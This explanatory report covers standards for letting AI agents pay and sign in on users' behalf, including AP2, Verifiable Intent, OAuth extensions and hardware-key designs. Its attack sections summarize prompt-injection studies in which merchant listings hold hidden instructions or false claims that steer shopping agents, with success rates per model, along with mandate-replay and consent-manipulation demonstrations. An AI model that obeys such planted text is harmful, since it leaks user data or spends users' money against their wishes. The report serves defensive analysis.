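The documentation mentions a possible third model, in which verifiers would directly trust a user's key, such as a passkey. This would suit the FIDO Alliance, but the payments group would first have to specify how a passkey, which is normally used only to sign in, could approve a mandate.

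### How AP2 and Verifiable Intent divide the work

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as defining the user's authorization and Verifiable Intent as proving it. An issuer, network or merchant should be able to check the proof without relying on another company's private logs.

In the shoe purchase, AP2 specifies that the credentials provider checks the payment before releasing a token, shop A checks the order, and both sides return receipts. Verifiable Intent would supply the chain of signatures behind the user's limits, starting with a company that vouches for the user's card and device. An issuer unfamiliar with the agent could follow that chain to the 100-dollar limit.

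The two texts do not follow this division closely, though it is a sensible plan for the working group. AP2 version 0.2 also defines a credential format, a set of constraints, rules for checking them and a procedure for assembling evidence in a dispute. Both texts use the same kind of signed record and many of the same constraints. AP2 adds limits on the means of payment, the payment date and the services that may start a bank transfer.

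Constraint names are also inconsistent in AP2. The price limit is named "payment.amount_range", without the "mandate" prefix that Borthwick and Msebenzi give for Verifiable Intent, but AP2's security notes add that prefix to "payment.reference". A wrong prefix alone would stop the 92-dollar purchase.

Verifiable Intent calls for the user's device to sign the limits, but AP2 also allows the agent company to sign them. If the payments group combines the two texts, it will have to decide whether a mandate without the user's signature counts as verifiable intent.

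### Version 0.2 at the end of 2026

Version 0.2 seems to have been the latest version of AP2 as of early December 2026. The documentation was still headed "v0.2" in late August, and UCP's draft extension refers to the same version.

Use of AP2 also appears to be at an early stage. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment, so they built their own for their August analysis. Google's sample programs use mock payment companies, and the documentation describes full delegation of purchases as something expected only "in the near future".

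Version 0.2 leaves several gaps for a successor to fill. It does not let one shopping agent pass a mandate to another, a feature South called for in 2025. It also lacks a standard way to cancel a mandate, so a user who finds the shoes in a local shop on the third day has to rely on the agent to stop looking. AP2 recommends that agents offer a way to manage active mandates, but it makes no such recommendation for an outside wallet that signed them.

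AP2 allows for format changes by including a version number in the name of each mandate type, such as "mandate.payment.1". A verifier must match the whole name exactly. If the FIDO Alliance makes an incompatible change, the names of new mandates will end in 2, and a shop or wallet that supports only the first version will reject them. Companies that adopt AP2 now may therefore have to support two formats for a while.

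## From May 2026: letting an agent sign in without the user's credentials

AP2 and Verifiable Intent let an agent prove that a payment is within the user's limits, but they don't let it sign in for the user. The FIDO Alliance's Agentic Authentication group, whose chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is responsible for that problem. The Alliance wants users to be able to let agents sign in for them without giving the agents "raw user credentials", see what the agents do, and revoke their access.

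The group says it will produce technical extensions, profiles, architectural frameworks and best practices. An extension adds a function to an existing specification, such as WebAuthn. A profile narrows the options a standard leaves open, so that different companies' products work together. An architectural framework describes which party does what. The list includes no new protocol, so the group probably means to adapt passkeys and OAuth.

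In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described FIDO's work on authenticators for agents as "still in early phases". The post said that people commonly give agents their own passwords, and that the problem is harder for consumer services than for employers. An employer can issue an identity to each agent it runs, but an online shop has little control over its customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent from a person. NIST concluded that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

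*AI Identity*, an April 2026 review of about 80 sources by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, cites a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities. Most of the others use shared keys or an employee's credentials.

Suppose a user wants an agent to refill a prescription from an online pharmacy every month. The account also contains the user's medical history, home address and saved card. The agent should be able to order the refill without reading the history, and should ask before changing the address. Specialists have proposed four main designs for this kind of access, and a pharmacy could combine them.

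| Design | What the agent holds | What the pharmacy learns | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | A token with limited permissions | The user and, with newer tokens, the agent | The token expires or the pharmacy cancels it |
| Credential manager | A reference to a stored credential, or a short-lived token | Often only that somebody signed in as the user | The manager disables the reference |
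| Agent's own hardware key | No key; it asks a separate program to sign | The user, the agent and its limits | The limits expire or the pharmacy removes the public key |
| Human approval | A token for one operation | That an entitled person approved the operation | The person refuses, or the token expires |

### OAuth tokens issued for an agent

With OAuth, the user signs in on the pharmacy's own page and approves "order refills" but not "read medical history". The pharmacy's authorization server then issues the agent an access token limited to refills. The user keeps the passkey and can cancel the token.

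But the pharmacy may not be able to tell from an ordinary token that an agent is acting. Otsuka and colleagues describe on-behalf-of tokens as the solution. The agent sends the authorization server both its own credential and the user's original token, and the server issues a new token that identifies the user and the agent in separate fields.

Another weakness is that tokens can be stolen. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026), the identity consultant Heather Flanagan compares many OAuth tokens to cash, because anyone who has one can use it. An existing OAuth extension called DPoP ties the token to a private key, which the agent's software must use to sign each request.

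The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body responsible for OAuth, is considering a second way to do this. Its OAuth group met online on 14 September to discuss tying tokens to a standard signature over the web request, a technique that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also uses. The meeting was one of a series the group held in September to review old assumptions about how OAuth works, and more are scheduled for October. Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal does not make it a standard.

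OAuth permissions can also be more precise than "order refills". NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that describes a permission in structured fields. With it, the pharmacy could issue a token for one refill of a particular medicine, delivered to the user's home address.

The agent can't use OAuth until the pharmacy supports it, however. If the pharmacy has never let outside software into customers' accounts, it has to build an authorization server, a set of permissions and a page where customers can cancel them.

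### A credential manager that signs in for the agent

At a site without OAuth, a program that already stores the user's credentials could handle the sign-in. Otsuka and colleagues describe the general design under the name "token vault":

1. The user stores the pharmacy credential in the vault and allows the agent to use it.
2. The vault gives the agent a handle, which is a reference that contains no part of the credential.
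3. When the agent needs something from the pharmacy, it presents the handle to the vault.
4. The vault either makes the request itself or gives the agent a short-lived token that is good for that one request.

An attacker who copies everything the agent holds does not get the password. The user can cut off the agent by disabling the handle. A vault that signs in with the user's ordinary credential also requires no changes at the pharmacy, which is a big advantage over OAuth.

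But the pharmacy then sees a normal sign-in and cannot tell that an agent is acting. This design can remove the clear boundary that the FIDO group wants between the user's actions and the agent's.

If the vault enters the password and then gives the agent the open browser session, the agent can read the medical history just as the user can. To prevent that, the vault would have to stay between the agent and the pharmacy's site and be able to distinguish a refill from an address change.

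A credential manager could technically sign in with a stored passkey while the user is asleep, but WebAuthn has no status bit to show that an agent is acting on the user's earlier consent. The FIDO group could define an extension for this, but the pharmacy would still have to trust the credential manager to report such sign-ins accurately.

Some vendors say they are working on designs of this general kind. DePriest, Wang and Malnick wrote in *NIST and AI agents* (April 2026) that 1Password was developing an "agent identity architecture" that would work with existing systems. This is a company's description of its plans, and it includes no evidence of how the product would withstand an agent controlled by an attacker.

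HashiCorp's Vault, a product that companies use to store passwords and keys, is further along. According to Otsuka and colleagues, version 1.21 lets an agent collect stored secrets by proving its identity, so it doesn't need a separate password for the vault. This protects the secrets less than a handle would, because the agent receives them.

### A key of the agent's own

An agent can sign in with its own key pair, which the service recognizes as the agent's, instead of using the user's credential. Companies already do this for programs on their own servers with a system called SPIFFE. Before issuing a certificate, SPIFFE's software checks which account a program runs under and which software image it came from. SPIFFE is the only technology that Otsuka and colleagues rate as ready for production, and the payments company Block uses it. But it identifies a program and does not define what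 the program may do, and it works best on computers the company controls.

In *Agent Authenticator* (November 2026), the independent researcher Ganesan proposes a version that would work on a personal laptop as well as in the cloud. Ganesan designed it mainly for agents that write and publish software, but it could also work for the pharmacy.

The design separates three programs. The agent, including its AI model, is untrusted. The runtime starts the agent and controls its network connections. The authenticator checks requests and signs them with keys in secure hardware, such as the laptop's security chip. Registration works like this:

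1. The runtime asks the pharmacy to register the agent, and the pharmacy replies with a random value.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for this agent at this pharmacy. It also produces evidence of how well the hardware protects the private key, and links the evidence to the random value.
3. The authenticator shows the user a mandate in plain language. In Ganesan's paper a mandate covers any action at a service, not just purchases. It names the agent's key, the allowed services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time.
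4. The user signs the mandate with a passkey.
5. The pharmacy checks the evidence, the signature and the mandate. It then files the agent's public key under the user's account, separately from the user's passkey.

Ganesan replaces the passkey's usual random challenge with the hash of the mandate, so existing phones and security keys could sign mandates without modification. The same method could let a passkey approve an AP2 mandate. AP2 does not yet specify how to do this.

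A standard passkey prompt names the site but does not show the mandate, so the user has to trust the program that displayed the mandate's text. A passkey also works for only one site, so the pharmacy can check the signature itself only if the user signed with their passkey for the pharmacy. Otherwise, the pharmacy has to trust another company's check.

When the agent later orders a refill, the authenticator first compares the action with the mandate. If the mandate allows it, the authenticator signs a record $d$ with the agent's private key $sk_A$. In simplified form,

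$$
\begin{aligned}
d &= (\text{site},\ \text{challenge},\ H(M),\ \text{action},\ \ell,\ n,\ mb,\ ha)\\
\sigma_A &= \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_A}(d)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $H(M)$ is the hash of the mandate, $\ell$ is the level of hardware protection and $n$ is a counter. The bit $mb$ means that the agent is acting within its mandate, and $ha$ means that a person approved this particular action. They replace the "user present" and "user verified" bits of a passkey.

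The runtime fills in the site's identity from the live connection, much as a browser does for a passkey, so the sign-in is phishing-resistant even if a planted instruction sends the agent to a fake pharmacy.

The real pharmacy itself checks the signature, challenge, counter, mandate and action, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key. If the counter has not increased, the pharmacy revokes the agent's key, which is stricter than what W3C requires for passkeys.

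The protection level runs from 0, for keys in ordinary software, to 3, for hardware that also isolates the agent's code. A laptop with a security chip typically reaches level 2. The pharmacy could set a minimum level without understanding every manufacturer's evidence.

Ganesan's design also addresses the FIDO Alliance's demand for auditability. The authenticator records every action it signs or refuses, and each record contains the hash of the previous one. Every signed request includes the latest hash, so the user's computer cannot later change the records it has sent to the service undetected. The records cover only actions at services. Only the agent's own runtime reports changes to files on the laptop, and the design labels those reports as coming from the runtime.

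### What the Agent Authenticator leaves unsolved

Ganesan has not built a complete version of the design and reports no measurements of speed, cost or ease of use. The evidence is a comparison with five real incidents. Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three and limited the damage in the other two.

The judgment is most convincing for the Nx attack of 2025, in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Keys stored in hardware would not have been on the disk to collect. The judgment is less convincing where the result depends on the mandate, as in an incident where text planted on GitHub led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories. The design would contain that attack only if the user had limited the agent to a few repositories, and people in a hurry tend to grant more. Ganesan also used these incidents to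 decide what the design should protect against, so they are not an independent test of it.

The security argument assumes that no attacker has administrator rights on the user's computer, that the secure hardware is sound, and that nobody knowingly approves a harmful action. It also assumes an honest identity provider, the service that manages sign-ins for an employer's staff.

Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature. Even without administrator rights, malicious software on the same laptop might therefore pass itself off as the agent and use the key, though it could not copy it. Ganesan's fallback is human approval for the riskiest actions, such as changing the pharmacy's delivery address.

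### A fresh human approval for each risky action

Many agents already ask the user before they do something important. But if the agent asks the question and reports the answer, the pharmacy has no other evidence that the user approved.

Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, a draft from June, let the service demand the approval instead. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, explains the steps, which for the pharmacy would be:

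1. The agent asks the pharmacy to send future orders to a new address.
2. The pharmacy refuses for now and returns a signed challenge. It describes the exact change, gives the reason for requiring approval and names the authorization server that should handle it.
3. The agent passes the challenge on to the client, the application that the user works with. If the agent alters the address on the way, the signature no longer matches.
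4. The client presents the challenge to the authorization server, which decides who has to approve. For a personal account that is normally the user. At a company it might be a compliance department.
5. After approval, the server issues a token that covers only this change.
6. The agent repeats its request with the new token. The pharmacy checks that the token matches the change it described and then updates the address.

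The agent never holds the user's passkey and keeps no authority to change the address again. DeCock, who works for the identity software company Duende, calls the draft early but important.

South's suggestion of sending approval requests to the user's phone relies on an older OpenID standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent starts by contacting the identity provider directly. Otsuka and colleagues find CIBA useful when the user has no browser session open, but think it cannot keep up with the number of requests that autonomous agents generate.

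In Ganesan's design, the user's passkey signs the hash of $d$, the record of the action. The approval therefore covers one address change at one site, and the pharmacy can check it directly. The user can approve the change on a phone even if the agent runs in a data center.

iProov, a company that sells face verification, has its own experimental protocol, the Human Approval and Presence Specification. According to McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, it links a provider's statement that a person was present and approved to a machine-readable action. A pharmacy using it would therefore depend on the provider that made the statement, whereas with a passkey it could rely on a key it had registered itself.

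Hardware makers are also interested. The FIDO Alliance lists a Tech Times article headlined "YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows". A YubiKey is a small security key that the user touches to sign in. A touch can show that someone was present, but the key has no screen, so the user needs another trustworthy display to see what they are approving.

All these methods can cause the consent fatigue that South described. NIST compares it to an attack in which criminals flood a user with sign-in requests until the user accepts one. Approvals therefore work best when they are rare. The pharmacy could allow monthly refills under the existing permission and ask the user only when the address changes, which might happen once in several years. NIST also warns that an agent can use a feature meant for clarifying questions to ask the user for a password.

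### Why OAuth handles one agent well and a chain badly

When a single agent deals directly with the pharmacy, the pharmacy controls the sign-in page, defines the permissions and checks the token, so it does not have to interpret another company's rules. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles this single step of delegation well.

Now suppose the user's household agent passes the prescription to a specialist health agent from another company, and the health agent contacts the pharmacy. The user approved the household agent but may never have heard of the health agent.

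If the household agent gives the health agent its token, the pharmacy sees the household agent instead of the health agent, and the health agent gets every permission in the token. The on-behalf-of token has fields for a user and an agent, but the pharmacy also needs proof that each agent in between had the right to pass the task on. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no widely used token format carried a complete delegation chain that every service along it could verify.

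South's rule that each step may only narrow the permissions is also hard to enforce, because the pharmacy has to be able to compare them. The household agent may have permission to "handle health errands", while the pharmacy's permission is "order refills". A person can guess that the second is part of the first, but a program cannot tell unless both companies use the same vocabulary. Structured permissions help only if the companies also agree on what the fields mean.

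Finally, the pharmacy may have no reason to trust the company that vouches for the household agent, even if its signature is valid.

The IETF has since made progress on moving authority between companies. DeCock reported in August that its steering group had approved a specification called Identity Chaining, which puts it on course to become a Proposed Standard. Suppose the household agent's company and the pharmacy both support it:

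1. The first company's software sends the user's token to its own authorization server.
2. That server returns a short-lived grant meant only for the pharmacy.
3. The software presents the grant to the pharmacy's authorization server.
4. The pharmacy's server checks the grant and issues its own access token.

The pharmacy learns who originally authorized the request, what that person allowed and which company vouches for it. A related draft lets the first company remove internal details before it makes the grant.

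This works well for two companies with a contract but is less useful for consumers. A pharmacy, for example, would have to decide whether to trust the authorization server of every agent company whose customers use it, and each further agent can add another company to assess.

Ganesan applies the same narrowing rule to mandates and their expiry times, and also requires hardware evidence for every agent's key. As before, checking the rule depends on a shared vocabulary, which the paper does not supply.

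### Many drafts and little agreement

Many others are working on the same problem as the FIDO group. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), the OAuth group counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation on 1 June, all from the previous six months. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation alone. George Fletcher, who had used an AI model to find and sort them, said there were more than one person could read.

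Bjorn Hjelm complained at the same meeting that people were proposing solutions before they had agreed on the problem. Pieter Kasselman wanted to separate quick fixes to existing OAuth systems from changes that could take nearly a decade because companies would have to replace infrastructure. That distinction is useful for the FIDO group too, because a profile that specifies how services issue OAuth tokens to agents could arrive fairly soon, but an agent key that every website accepts would take much longer.

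Dick Hardt argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents and promoted AAuth, a protocol in which each agent has its own key and signs every request. Hardt reported three deployments, with four more on the way. By November Hardt was writing to the OAuth group about an AAuth working group at the OpenID Foundation, according to the IETF (2026) mailing list. The FIDO group may therefore have to choose between OAuth and AAuth or support both.

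NIST is trying to show companies how to use what already exists. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked for advice on a demonstration project and began with how enterprises use agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and whether it should depend on hardware, software or an organization's boundaries. The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's August post drew on these comments, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the series in October.

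What an agent's identity refers to was still an open question at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that specialists there discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Thousands of users may run the same health agent, and if one copy misbehaves, the pharmacy needs to block that copy without blocking the others.

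Flanagan worries more about privacy. A pharmacy may need to know that an agent has permission to order a refill, but not what else it does. If the agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a landlord and a recruitment site, those companies could combine their records and learn about the user's illness, budget and job search. Ganesan's design makes this harder by using a separate key for each service. But Ganesan acknowledges that the hardware evidence can still link the accounts, and leaves a remedy to future work.

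## What signed authorization does and does not protect against

AP2, Verifiable Intent and most of the sign-in designs depend on signatures. A valid signature ties an exact text to a key. If the verifier trusts whoever vouched for that key, the signature also ties the text to a user or an agent company.

A signature does not show how the signer arrived at the text. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight high-risk. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight, and none required a forged signature.

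Suppose a user wants "a good winter coat" and lets an agent buy one from either of two shops for at most 300 euros. The purchase can go wrong in several ways even if every signature is valid.

### False product claims inside the limits

A shopping agent has to read product descriptions written by merchants, and a dishonest merchant can hide instructions in them. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this attack in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping agent on AP2's original flow with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes, ten times under each condition. With ordinary descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When one description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten runs, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the request. In ten further runs, a malicious user tried to extract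 other customers' data and succeeded twice. Ten runs of a single task show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it would work elsewhere.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a much larger test on Google's unmodified sample agent for version 0.2. The attacker was a shop that controlled only the text of its listings, and all the users and cards were fictional.

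| What the false text tried to achieve | Model | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent look up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| Put something in the cart that differs from the listing | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Make the agent choose a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

These rates apply to a persistent attacker, because Louck and colleagues improved the wording of the attacks over three rounds. In the first round, the top two attacks succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time. For the third attack, the researchers scored the agent's recommendation, not a completed payment.

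The first attack happens before any mandate exists, so no limit in a mandate can stop it. It is also the easiest to fix, because the company that stores the payment methods can refuse requests for any account except the signed-in user's. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug.

The third attack is the hardest for signed limits to stop. Its text makes a false statement, for example about which products are in stock, but contains no instruction, so a model's training to ignore commands in product descriptions does not apply. The agent then picks a real product at its advertised price, and the signed order matches the listing.

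This attack worked on seventeen Google models in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41.1%. It worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2%, because that model treated the claim as something to check, for instance by asking the merchant. So a model can learn to resist the attack, but paying for a more capable one doesn't guarantee resistance, since the attack worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.1% of trials. AP2 isn't the cause, because the attack also worked on two unrelated agent systems, in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials. On those systems, that outcome never occurred in the trials without the false claim.

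Google's consumer assistant rejected the false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when the assistant read the same text on a web page. Its filter seems to protect against text pasted into the chat, which is the channel a dishonest shop is least likely to use.

AP2's designers expected agents to be misled, and AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* relies on the signed limits to keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded". If the coat that the user would have chosen costs $p$ and the signed maximum is $M$, a misled agent can overspend on one purchase by at most

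$$M - p$$

If a suitable coat costs $p = 140$ euros and the maximum $M$ is 300 euros, the bound is 160 euros. This bound holds, but the user chooses $M$ before knowing $p$ and has a reason to allow a margin.

Louck and colleagues also checked how much the limits would catch. The sample agent in their main test had a user present to confirm the order, and its mandates contained no limits at all. Google's sample for absent users does set a maximum and a list of allowed payees. The researchers did not attack that agent directly, but applied its two checks to the results of successful attacks on 27 models:

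- The list of payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect the payment.
- A maximum equal to the advertised price stopped all 534 attempts to inflate it.
- The maximum stopped none of the 597 unrequested extras, because these did not change the total.
- A tight maximum stopped all 567 switches to a more expensive product, but a generous one would have let them through.

AP2's item check should catch extra items, but it doesn't protect against a malicious shop when that shop performs the check. Having the agent's signing code compare the items too would be safer.

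The researchers' defense, A-VIP, compares the signed cart with the listing the agent saw. It caught altered carts without rejecting legitimate ones, but accepted all 68 carts from the false-claim attack because nothing in them was inconsistent. A second rule for those cases requires the user to confirm when the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but also all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product without a stated budget.

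If the user has stated a budget, A-VIP does not prompt them. Louck and colleagues recommend budgets because they avoid needless questions "without reducing coverage". That claim is hard to accept for an agent that buys on its own, because its user will normally have signed a maximum. A-VIP would then let the agent switch from a 140-euro coat to a 290-euro one without prompting the user.

### Using one mandate twice

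Software that gets no answer often sends its request again. If the first request did arrive, a payment system that checks only signatures and expiry dates may charge the user twice. An attacker who copies a mandate from a debugging log can deliberately resend it to the same merchant or send it to a different one.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied both problems at eBay before version 0.2 of AP2 came out. They put a verifier between the agent and the merchant that works as follows:

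1. It checks the signature and rejects mandates older than a set time, 60 seconds in their design.
2. It hashes the details of the actual request and compares the result with a hash in the signed mandate. This is context binding.
3. It looks up the mandate's single-use nonce in a registry. If the nonce is new, the verifier records it in the same operation, so two simultaneous requests cannot both pass.
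4. It forwards the request to the merchant's side.

The hash in the second step is

$$H_{\text{ctx}} = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{task} \,\|\, \text{agent} \,\|\, \text{merchant} \,\|\, \text{scope})$$

In simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks, while one that also enforced single use and context binding stopped all of them. Single use alone missed redirected requests, and context binding alone missed repeated requests to the same merchant. At 10,000 requests a second, the full check took about 3.8 milliseconds, mostly for ordinary signature verification. The registry added about one millisecond.

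The perfect score was expected, because the simulated attacks were the ones the two checks are designed to stop, and the checks follow fixed rules. A lower score would have meant a bug. The useful results are that each check is necessary and that both add little overhead.

The memory estimate needs more caution because the test lasted only ten seconds. In that time the registry peaked at about 12 megabytes, holding at most 100,000 entries of roughly 120 bytes each. An AP2 open mandate can last a week, and a week of entries at the same rate would take about 700 gigabytes. A card network could easily store that much, but a small wallet company might not want to.

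AP2 version 0.2 has since added most of the context binding, but it still relies mainly on the agent to ensure that each authorization is used only once. Lan's timings suggest that speed concerns don't justify leaving this to the agent.

Mandates for repeated purchases also raise the question of what the running total should count. *ActWithin* (2026), a November study of delegated payments in batches, notes that AP2 counts approvals and presented mandates, so a budget for completed payments needs a rule for converting those counts into completed payments. Suppose the user allows 500 euros in total and the agent presents two 300-euro payments at once. If the verifier counts only completed payments, both may pass. If it counts every attempt, a failed 300-euro payment blocks the next one even though no money has moved. A sensible rule would reserve the 300 euros at the first attempt and release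 them if the payment fails.

### A purchase that meets every limit and is still wrong

An agent can also buy the wrong coat without any attack. The user wants a coat that is warm and fits well, and that still looks right at work. The mandate can list shops, product codes and a maximum price. Let $A$ be the set of orders that satisfy the mandate and $W$ the set that the user would be happy with. Then

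$$
\begin{aligned}
A \setminus W &= \text{wrong purchases that the mandate allows}\\
W \setminus A &= \text{good purchases that it blocks}
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding constraints shrinks the first set but usually enlarges the second. A mandate for one exact coat in one size leaves little room for error, but the user has to do most of the shopping before writing it.

TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* gives an example that it credits to lawyers at the firm Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller. The ticket satisfies the instruction but is useless, because the traveler has to clear customs and check the bags in again during a one-hour connection.

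AP2 accepts new kinds of constraint, as long as whoever defines one gives it a unique name, a data format and a method for evaluating it. A minimum connection time would be easy to add, and it would have prevented the bad booking. But the user or the agent has to think of each constraint before signing, and both are likely to forget something. Some requirements are also too subjective to define this way. If a user asks for a "good" coat, no single evaluation method for "good" would suit every buyer.

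Software could also compare the order with the user's original words. Louck and colleagues tried this with language models that measure similarity in meaning, and it was reliable only when the request named a particular product. A request for a type of product is not very similar to any single item, so a threshold strict enough to catch attacks also rejected many legitimate orders. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among five gaps in agent identity that they think engineering alone will not close.

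For many purchases, the practical protection against an agent's mistakes lies outside the protocol. A user can often return an unwanted coat, losing some time and perhaps the postage. An unattended agent is a worse choice for booking a nonrefundable flight, so it makes more sense to let the agent search and have the traveler approve the booking.

### Approving without understanding

AP2 relies on the trusted surface, the screen on which the user approves a mandate, to obtain informed consent. In one demonstration, Aviv and colleagues show that this consent can fail even when the screen hides nothing.

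The user asks for a camera costing at most 50 dollars. One part of the agent should flag any proposed mandate that differs from the request, but a change to its written instructions has made it more lenient. A dishonest merchant states in its terms that the purchase may need up to 80 dollars of "headroom" and that the payee will be named at checkout. The agent turns these terms into a mandate with an 80-dollar maximum and no list of payees. The screen displays both facts along with the merchant's explanation, and the user approves. The merchant later charges 80 dollars for the same camera, and the transaction passes every check.

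The demonstration shows that the maximum is only as reliable as the process that sets it. It does not show how many users would be deceived, because Aviv and colleagues assumed the user's approval and did not test it on people.

The proposed remedy is for the trusted surface to show the exact maximum amount, warn the user when payees are unrestricted, and reject any maximum above what the user asked for. The last step works only if the trusted surface receives the user's original limit from a source other than the agent. A form in which the user types "50 dollars" would work, and may be better than a conversation for this one field.

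### Enrolling an impostor

The wrong person can also sign a clear and sensible mandate. Soffio, speaking for Prove, objects that AP2 and Verifiable Intent do not establish who is at the start of the chain. Prove has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells identity checks, but the objection is accurate.

In the fifth demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, an impostor with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent. Google's sample code lets the agent attach risk information to a payment, and no one checks where it came from. The impostor's agent reports a low risk and claims that the cardholder has already passed an extra check. A payment company that believed this would skip the real check, such as a one-time code. The fix is to accept risk information only if an authorized party has signed it.

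The protocols' supporters can reply that banks already have to identify their customers. If the bank that issued the card also vouches for the user's key, it can rely on that earlier check. The process is weakest when the bank links a new phone to an existing customer. Card networks can set requirements for this step even if the protocols do not. Visa's rules now call for consent and identity checks before an agent stores a card, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight payment disputes.

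Better identity checks would not have helped the camera buyer, who was exactly who they claimed to be.

### Who bears the loss

AP2's first documentation raised the question of whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment network is accountable for a fraudulent or mistaken purchase. AP2 still only supplies evidence, and the card network decides who is accountable.

Much depends on whether the law treats the payment as unauthorized. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says a threshold question in such a dispute is whether the agent acted within the authority the consumer gave it. That authority can be implied, as when a user tells an agent to place the regular grocery order every Sunday and leaves it some discretion.

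The United States has separate rules for credit cards and for debit cards:

- Regulation Z covers credit cards. A use is unauthorized if the person had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's conduct gave others good reason to believe in it. The cardholder's loss from unauthorized use is limited to 50 dollars.
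- Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers. It generally does not count a transfer as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person access to the account. Under the official commentary, the consumer is liable even when that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting their transfers.

Chargeflow notes that regulators have not applied these definitions to AI agents. The word "person" in Regulation E may not even cover an agent or the company that runs it. If it did, a user whose agent spent $400 against a $200 limit could be worse off with a debit card than with a credit card.

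The EU's payment services directive, PSD2, treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If the customer denies consent, a record that somebody used the card or app does not necessarily prove consent. Customers who act fraudulently or with gross negligence can lose this protection. PSD2 also allows a refund of some payments collected through a merchant if the customer did not approve an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably expect.

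A signed mandate could shift some losses to consumers under both systems. If a user signs a mandate for a coat costing up to 300 euros and the agent buys an ugly one for 290, the mandate is good evidence that the user authorized the payment, and its limit makes it hard to argue that the price was unexpected. In Europe, a bank's terms could also define signing a mandate as consent. The user may still have a claim against the shop if the listing was false, but that is a separate dispute that depends on other evidence.

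The mandate can also help the consumer. If the agent pays 400 euros against a limit of 300, the user can prove the limit, and the company that released the payment token has to explain why it ignored that limit. Without a mandate, the user might have only a chat log held by the agent company. PSD2's rule on evidence matters most when a thief has signed the mandate, because a valid signature would not settle in the bank's favor whether the user authorized the payment.

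Card networks have begun to write their own rules for agent payments. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April. Chargeflow reports that the October edition makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The same rules require the agent to buy only within the cardholder's criteria, but they do not cover what happens when the cardholder disputes a purchase outside those criteria. TinyFish found no dispute category for agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides. A network's rules also cannot override consumers' legal protections, so Visa's clause probably matters most where the law is unclear.

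American Express, by contrast, promised in April to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. Worldpay's *Agentic Commerce Liability Is Still Being Written* points out that this promise does not settle what losses the merchant has to absorb.

In an ordinary online card sale, the merchant currently bears the loss from a successful dispute unless authenticating the cardholder has shifted fraud losses to the issuer. The usual authentication method, 3-D Secure, was designed for a person with a device. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* finds that the closest fit for agents is an exemption meant for corporate purchasing. Worldpay says that without a signed mandate, a disagreement between agent and shopper becomes a "coin flip", and that issuers tend to side with the cardholder. Merchants therefore have a strong reason to want mandates, and consumer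 groups have just as much reason to read the terms that come with them.

These arrangements often leave out the agent's developer. Chargeflow finds no card network rule that makes the agent platform liable for a disputed purchase, although the platform's contracts may. This weakens the developer's incentive to make the agent harder to mislead, even though the developer is best able to do so.

### Checking authority at the moment of payment

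Liability rules apply after the money has moved. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter check just before it moves. They work for ChainIT, which sells the system they describe, and their paper is mainly about companies.

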